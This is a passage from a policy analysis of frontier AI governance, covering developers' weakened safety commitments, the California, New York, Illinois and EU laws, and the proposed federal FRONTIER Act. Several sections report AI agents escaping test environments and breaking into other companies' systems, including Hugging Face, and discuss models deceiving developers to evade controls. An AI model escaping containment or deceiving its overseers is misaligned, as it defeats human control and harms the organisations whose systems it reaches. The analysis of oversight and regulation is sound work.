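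OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is harder to judge. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. In the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates frontier models. He says talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

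Developers have secrets worth protecting, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule for a good cause. Without the investigation's evidence, outsiders cannot know whether that happened here. But every step of a safety framework depends on employees who are willing to report bad results, and the three researchers wrote that they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Even a justified dismissal could have that effect if colleagues don't trust the explanation. OpenAI's framework referred to a whistleblower policy but, unlike Anthropic's, did not promise to protect employees from retaliation.

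### Promises before and after

Several developers have weakened their promises. The comparison below draws on Stelling and colleagues for xAI and on Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* for Anthropic, whose framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. For OpenAI's framework, it uses AGORA's summary of the 2023 version, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, and an article on the 2025 revision, *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) covers the access OpenAI offered to outside evaluators.

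| Promise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025: warning law enforcement | xAI would notify them "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| xAI, August 2025: outside testing | Qualified outsiders would test its safeguards | Vetted outsiders may receive unredacted versions of its publications |
| OpenAI, 2025: high-risk models | The model's risk level limits its development and release | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
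| Anthropic, February 2026: pausing | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Language removed; Anthropic will "strive to advance" recommendations for the whole industry |
| Anthropic, February 2026: protecting models from theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment at a higher capability level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
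| Anthropic, February 2026: next threshold for automated AI research | A model that can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | A model that can compress "two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026: outside evaluators | "employee level" access | A pilot programme that appears "much more restrictive", according to NPR |

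xAI's changes are the least defensible. Its draft framework had set specific capability thresholds, and in July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity. The final version, published the next month, had no such thresholds. xAI gave no clear reason for its changes, so an outsider cannot tell whether it had learned something or simply removed an obstacle.

Anthropic's promise to pause was never absolute. The 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The third version, about two and a half years after the first, dropped the promise.

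In return, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks. It also published a list of safety goals, kept its existing safeguards, and promised to try to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost was comparable. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later viewed it more favourably. They think it is better to admit that a promise is unrealistic than to keep it on paper and break it. They also relay Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged honest testing, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A statute could create the same incentive if it let developers decide when they had crossed a threshold.

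Mowshowitz is less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complaining that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models if someone else releases one first. He reports that some people now consider developers' safety commitments worthless. That view goes too far, since Anthropic did once hold back its most capable model. But even on the sympathetic explanation, the developer that first promised to stop concluded that it could not keep such a promise alone, which strongly supports the case for legislation.

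Laws in California and the European Union now make parts of these frameworks binding. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with those laws. The company's Preparedness Framework continues to cover practices that go beyond legal requirements, and OpenAI can still change those practices.

### No company can bind its rivals

Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise is a collective-action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. Suppose two developers can each slow down or race. If both slow down, both have time to make their models safe and neither falls behind. If only one slows down, it loses customers and researchers to the other, which builds the dangerous model anyway. Racing is the better choice for each developer whatever the other does, even though both would prefer to slow down together.

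Clauses about rivals' behaviour can make this worse. If one company releases a risky model, a second may relax its safeguards because its framework allows it to respond to such a release. A third may then relax its own because two competitors have lower standards. Safety would decline across the industry even though the second and third companies had followed their own rules.

The leaders of the main developers accept much of this diagnosis. In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must improve frontier models more slowly. He promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, though its pilot appears to fall short. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction. But Anthropic's further steps depend on the whole industry joining in, and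 Amodei thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

There are two reasons not to accept this argument in full. First, OpenAI slowed down unilaterally in August and still released a leading model the following month, so competition leaves room for pauses of weeks, though perhaps not years. Second, a pause can achieve something even if rivals continue. Williams and Freund argue that it would credibly signal that the risks are serious and could push others to act, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable but still defends the release would not. They add that if Anthropic believes only common rules can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

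*Who Can Say No?* looks for measures that one company can take without waiting for others. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to answer three questions in public: who inside the organisation can stop a model, who outside checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. An acceptable answer includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. Zico Kolter's testimony about the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested would meet only part of this standard.

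Publishing these answers would not require a developer to slow down or reveal how its models work, so the collective-action problem is a poor excuse for refusing. The paper also examines fifty older mechanisms of control and finds that nearly all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Publication alone does not let an outsider stop anything. The paper leaves that to two later stages, first a contract that gives an outside supervisor the power to stop a model, and then a law that makes the arrangement permanent.

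OpenAI now wants common limits as well. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared yardstick of progress. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that developers would need safeguards before each increase in capability. Enforcing such limits would require someone to check every developer's measurements and act against any developer that exceeded the limit, and no developer has that authority over its competitors.

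## Duties already in law in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Legislatures can regulate every developer that operates in their territory, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and the EU's rules are also in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

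| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act, rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | As in California | As in California | Any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU; stricter duties for the most capable models |
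| What they publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | As in California | As in California, plus audit reports | A summary of training data |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | No, but the Commission can evaluate models |
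| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | Attorney general; the state emergency agency administers the law | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
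| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start a year later | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

### The American template

The three state laws have so much in common that DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an alert from a law firm, calls them a de facto national standard, though Congress could still displace them. They follow the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which requires a developer above the revenue threshold to:

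1. write, publish and follow a safety framework on ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks of using its own models internally;
2. publish a report with each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results;
3. send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months;
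4. report critical safety incidents to the same office.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

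The bar for a critical safety incident is similarly high. Most of the definition requires a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face apparently involved none of these. OpenAI might have had to report it under the last part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. But an agent can break out of a test environment without deceiving anyone, so a company could argue that it had nothing to report. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal raises the same doubt. Reports are exempt from public-records requests. The legislature and governor will receive an anonymised annual summary starting in 2027.

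SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This provision does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so it would probably not protect the communications with METR that Tomek Korbak says OpenAI fired him for.

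New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, and lets that office write further rules. The office could probably require reports of incidents like the Hugging Face attack without a new law. Large developers must share its running costs, so it should avoid the staff shortages that limit attorneys general.

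New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Unlike the California and Illinois laws, New York's does not protect whistleblowers.

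Illinois added a requirement for an annual audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have real power. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

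An analysis for the California Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 that would also have required audits, starting in 2030 to give a very young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law contains no such duty. Illinois gives the industry two years less. Its auditors check whether a developer complied with the law, which largely means following its own framework, but they do not check whether its models are safe. Even state officials who ask for the full report are entitled only to a redacted copy.

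### The European rules

Most of the EU's AI Act regulates AI products according to their use, but a separate chapter covers companies that provide general-purpose models, wherever they are headquartered. These companies must all document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

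A voluntary Code of Practice spells out the duties in detail. Companies that sign it write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They also agree to report incidents by fixed deadlines that vary with the type of harm.

The European Commission has had much stronger powers since August 2026. It can demand evaluations of a model, restrict its sale, and fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) adds that it can question a company's staff and order changes. None of the American laws gives an official comparable power over a model.

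### Making a company keep its own promises

All three state laws require a developer to publish and follow a safety framework that it writes itself, and the European code uses a version of this mechanism. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to notify the police "immediately" if it learns that a user is planning an attack, but then waits a week. Before 2026, outsiders could have done little except complain. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million because the company "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". He doesn't have to prove that the delay hurt anyone, or that he paid the company to keep its promise.

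If the framework had said only that the developer "may notify" the police, the same delay would break no promise, and the attorney general would have no case on this ground. xAI made this change of wording in August 2025, a month before California's governor signed SB 53. There is no evidence that the bill was the reason, but developers have an incentive to make such changes, because precise and demanding promises give the attorney general more to enforce than vague ones.

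The statutes do little to counter this. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for any of them, and requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each one. New York requires slightly more, a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" them. A company can also weaken its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and it did not forbid the change. SaferAI's researchers gave the median framework a score of 18%, so a company could comply fully with a typical framework and still do much less than they recommend.

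A developer can also limit the risk of fines by keeping its more ambitious practices in a separate document, as OpenAI does. This protection is only partial, because SB 53 also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

There are still good reasons to start this way. Legislators don't know which tests will matter in two years, and a framework can change faster than a statute. Publishing the frameworks lets outsiders compare companies, and a legislature can later turn the best common practices into minimum requirements. In 2024 California's legislature passed a more direct bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, but the governor vetoed it.

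Vague promises weaken the EU's rules less because the Act itself requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can therefore find a company's safeguards inadequate even if the company has fully followed its own framework. But the Commission has to show what adequate safeguards would have been, which is much harder technically than showing that a company broke a written promise.

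### Regulating the developer or the model

All these laws decide which companies have the heaviest duties by the computing power used to build their models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues for selecting companies by their own characteristics instead. Its sample rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one.

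Their first reason is that the computing power used to train a model is an increasingly poor guide to its danger. In September 2024, shortly before the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI's o1 showed that a model could do much better with more computing power to think about each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. Training power is also hard to measure, because it is unclear whether to include the power used to generate artificial training data or repeat a failed run. States could count it differently, and companies would have a reason to stay just below the threshold.

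Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many of the worst risks do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur among its staff, or quietly abolish an internal safety body. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. They compare developers to banks, whose failing procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI systems, they argue, need continuous supervision, as banks do, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them and developers keep changing them.

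The main objection is that a small company could build something dangerous for far less than $1 billion by copying published methods or modifying a model that someone else released. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not rule out other kinds of regulation, but want to concentrate scarce government expertise on the five to ten American companies at the frontier. That is a sensible priority as long as the most dangerous abilities appear first in the most expensive systems, but it would miss smaller developers as those abilities become cheaper to build.

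The state laws are already a compromise between statutory duties and private governance. They define frontier developers by computing power and impose heavier duties on those with high revenue, and many of those duties concern how the company runs itself. Revenue is a questionable test, because a laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors and train a frontier model before it had anything to sell. It would not need a safety framework. It would have to report critical incidents, but the fines for failing to do so apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. A test based on research spending would include this laboratory from the start.

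### Enforcement so far

California's SB 53 enables scrutiny such as the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's risk assessments. But the group cannot take OpenAI to court itself, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he relied on older laws instead of SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides only a fine for breaches of its safety rules, and he wants court-ordered changes. The fine is also small. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns the $1 million maximum in about ten minutes, whereas the European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion. A developer publicly found to have broken its safety promises could also lose customers, so the deterrent is larger than the fine alone, but a company facing a delay that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars might well prefer to pay the fine.

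The European Commission has moved faster than its reputation might suggest. On 31 July 2026, two days before its new powers began, officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people and had opened a channel for whistleblowers. By late August the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, calls the requests its first regulatory move under the Act.

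In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the incidents. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. According to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), the decision could slip into January, and these would be the first cases to test the rules for general-purpose models. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

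Before August, the Commission had trouble getting information. The Next Web reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that an agent had compromised another company's systems and "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The Commission can now fine a company for withholding information, but it still has to know what to request.

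The Commission may also lack jurisdiction over the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. If the exclusion applies, the Commission cannot punish developers for some of their most dangerous activities.

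Two replies are plausible. First, the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents reached real companies' systems, although the drafters were probably thinking of planned trials, not escapes. Second, the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to reduce risks that come from "development" as well as from sale and use. This argument is stronger if the agents ran on a model the company was already selling in Europe than if they ran on an unreleased one.

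American state law avoids this problem because SB 53 explicitly requires a developer's framework to address risks from both developing a model and using it internally. The state laws' weakness is their narrow definition of an incident, so an escape that injures nobody could go unreported in California. It could also go unpunished in the European Union, though for a different reason.

### What the laws leave to the companies

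None of the four laws governs what a developer writes in its charter, who sits on its board, or who may own its shares. Their rules on information come closest. A framework must describe the company's internal governance practices. California and Illinois also require large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. The developer must share those reports with its directors every quarter, except with a director whom the report accuses. This helps a board that wants to know about problems, but does not oblige it to act.

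New York and Illinois also require large developers to disclose their owners. A private company must name everyone with a stake of at least 5%, while a listed company must name only those with at least 50%. Based on October 2025 holdings, OpenAI would have to name its Foundation and Microsoft while it stays private. Anthropic, now listed, would not have to name Amazon or Google. Investors can find those stakes in Anthropic's securities filings, so they lose little information under the higher threshold, though the state disclosure also adds little to what they can already find. A developer that fails to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day.

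The four laws do not regulate who owns or controls a developer, so OpenAI could have carried out its recapitalization, and Anthropic its stock-market listing, on the same terms under all of them. The argument that regulation would cut developers off from investors is therefore weak against these statutes. The conditions that two attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI constrain a company's structure much more than any of the four laws do.

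Teodora Groza, who argued on Verfassungsblog against relying on product rules, suggests legal duties inside the companies themselves, such as mandatory safety boards with independent experts or observers appointed by a regulator. Her criticism fits the EU's Act better than the state laws, which cover internal use but mostly require a company to describe its safeguards without prescribing any. An observer inside OpenAI might have told the Commission about the July escape before the company disclosed it on its blog.

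## The FRONTIER Act and the rival federal proposals

Congress could replace the three state laws with a single federal law. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts.

The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which the two had circulated in June. That draft placed its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. It would also have displaced state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state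 laws* (2026). The July bill uses different thresholds, and its preemption clause has no expiry date. Co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam calls the bill "not perfect" but wants one that can pass this Congress, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office.

That looks unlikely. The House referred the bill to two committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further action as of early September. Even committee approval might not have helped much. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that Congress has not enacted by the end of its term in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

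### Three tiers of developer

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as California's law does, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on how much the company and its affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets these thresholds and duties, with each tier adding to the duties of the one before:

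| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, annual audit, risk summaries, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed private verifier |

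Suppose a developer has trained a model above the computing threshold, and over the past 36 months has earned $800 million and spent $3 billion on AI. It passes both tests for a large developer and neither test for a very large one. It would have to:

1. publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, with the results of its assessments of catastrophic risk;
2. report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and report to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
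3. write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change;
4. hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it followed the framework, and publish a redacted copy of the audit;
5. send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, normally every three months;
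6. register every year, pay a fee and name its main owners.

If this developer's revenue came in evenly, it earned about $267 million a year, too little to trigger California's heavier duties. The federal bill would therefore reach some companies before those duties do. Its spending test also adopts part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. But a company has to meet both the spending and revenue tests, so a laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

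The duty to report incidents is broader than California's because it covers any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Another co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, alluded to a model's escape that week, calling it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the bill would keep incident reports confidential and give Congress only anonymised totals.

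A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defends the narrow coverage by saying it lets smaller companies build new technology without federal red tape. That is a good reason to set high thresholds today, but it doesn't justify denying the Under Secretary the power to ever lower them.

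### Who sets the standard and who checks it

State laws let developers write their own safety frameworks without meeting any minimum standard. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year. If those requirements were demanding, a framework full of vague promises would no longer satisfy the law.

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses to assess them. The annual audit checks whether a developer kept its promises, whereas an IVO judges whether its framework, governance and safeguards are good enough. The process would work as follows:

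1. An applicant for a licence submits its testing methods and demonstrates its independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary must find every part of its plan adequate.
2. A developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond to the IVO's recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate.
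5. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Sending the report to both parties at once prevents managers from softening it before the government sees it. The companies' own frameworks do not offer this protection. The Under Secretary must also revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This gives the IVO a reason to be strict even though the developer pays it.

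The standard that IVOs would apply is more questionable. They would assess whether a model's safeguards are adequate to ensure that its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a developer expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits, and the model has a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Many people would refuse that gamble, especially if the benefits went mainly to the developer's customers while the disaster harmed everyone. The Under Secretary could set stricter methods for measuring risk, but could not change the definition.

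The bill is also unclear about what happens when a developer rejects an IVO's advice. It allows fines for developers that don't respond, but no provision clearly allows them for developers that respond and then do nothing. The Under Secretary must make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might cover these developers, although the phrase could refer to corrections by the IVOs instead. If the rules don't cover them, the main pressure on a developer that faced no imminent catastrophe would be publicity, since it must publish a redacted copy of each report within 30 days.

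### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover developers in every tier. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on a developer on 1 March.

1. The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close.
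2. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing within the Commerce Department, where the Secretary has to show adequate evidence for the order. A decision must follow within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses no later than 15 April, 45 days after it took effect.
4. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with written findings. If the Secretary does so on 14 April, the order lasts 90 days, until 13 July. Each renewal requires a new finding on the facts at that time.

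No court may review the provisional order before there is a final one, unless the developer argues that the Act itself violates the Constitution. Once the final order is issued, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The judge may overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it.

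The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure would replace improvised measures such as the government's action against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Officials could still use other powers if their action was not based substantially on that risk.

### What a violation would cost

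For most violations, the maximum fine is $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. If Anthropic failed to publish its framework for 30 days, it could owe $30 million. That is 0.18% of its $16.8 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about four hours of revenue.

The same fine would hurt the smaller developer in the earlier example far more. Revenue of $800 million over three years is about $730,000 a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would exceed the company's revenue. A flat fine is most severe for middle-tier companies and least severe for those with the most advanced models. The European Union's turnover-based fines largely avoid this problem.

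Even so, the bill is much tougher than California's law, which doesn't multiply the fine by the number of days a violation continues. Under the bill, a court could also order a developer to comply, which matters more than the fine to a company with billions in revenue. Anyone who violated an emergency order could owe $10 million a day. Thirty days of defiance would cost Anthropic $300 million, less than two days' revenue. But a person who wilfully violated the order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

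### Governance and ownership

The bill deals with internal governance only where it affects safety. A framework must cover the practices that ensure staff follow it, and auditors must assess whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power. An IVO can recommend changes to governance policies it considers inadequate, for example by advising a very large developer to give its safety committee more staff. The bill does not specify what companies' charters should contain or who should sit on their boards.

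The bill also has no capital-structure duty in the usual sense. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists none, and the bill's text supports that reading. But the text does include ownership disclosure requirements that the summary leaves out. A large developer must name its current owners when it registers, with the same thresholds as in New York and Illinois. A private company must also name anyone who held at least 5% of it in the previous five years.

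A developer may not build or operate a frontier model without a current registration, and the fine for a missing or false registration is up to $10,000 a day. However, the bill does not let the Under Secretary refuse a registration because of who owns the developer. Investors could keep the shares and voting rights they had negotiated. They would have more reason to worry about an emergency order, which could stop the sales they were counting on.

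### Which state laws would survive

The preemption clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The word "new" could lead to litigation because California's SB 53 predates the bill, but the official summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

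States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. They could also regulate the use of AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases of AI. California's attorney general could probably continue his lawsuit against OpenAI, because he relies on general laws. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive too, because it falls outside the three areas where the FRONTIER Act would override state law. This matters because the Act has no whistleblower protection of its own.

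The clause also has a timing problem. It has no starting date of its own, so it would normally take effect as soon as the bill became law, but the federal duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor would begin up to a year later. In the meantime, a developer could weaken or ignore its framework without breaching a state or federal rule. Congress could easily prevent this by delaying preemption until the federal duties apply.

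The sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. The three state laws differ little so far, by design, but the sponsors' argument will become stronger if states diverge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, expects stronger state laws soon. A federal law can be a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. The FRONTIER Act is a ceiling in its three areas. If Illinois wanted its auditors to judge whether models are safe as well as whether companies follow their frameworks, the bill would prevent it from requiring that.

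States would keep some enforcement power. Their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers under the federal act. But if the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop until the federal one ended. A federal government that wanted to protect a company could therefore halt a strong state case by filing its own and settling it cheaply, and a binding settlement might leave the state with nothing to pursue.

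### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Developers have tried to shape federal law. Khan notes that OpenAI released its June blueprint one day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders.

Anthropic published its own framework in June as well, calling for regulation that went beyond transparency. It wanted state rules to remain unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as its proposal, according to Quartz (2026). On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and Hashim describe the bill's terms, which differ from the FRONTIER Act's on several points.

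| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The Under Secretary, who can revise it | Congress; the Commerce Department cannot set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |
| Who verifies | Auditors, plus licensed IVOs for very large developers | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, before any court review | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
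| What state law survives | General laws and rules on use, children and state purchases | Mostly the same, but states could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |

Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, objects that evaluators without licences would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft prohibited developers from tying an evaluator's fee to the result, which would stop them from paying extra for a favourable report but not from replacing a strict evaluator with a lenient one the following year. Licensed evaluators would also be tempted to be lenient to keep clients, but under the FRONTIER Act an IVO that did so could lose its licence.

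The draft's rigidity is an equally serious fault. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law that displaces many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can evolve. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could not raise the standard in response to a new danger, and states could not act in the areas the draft preempted. Raising the standard would require another act of Congress.

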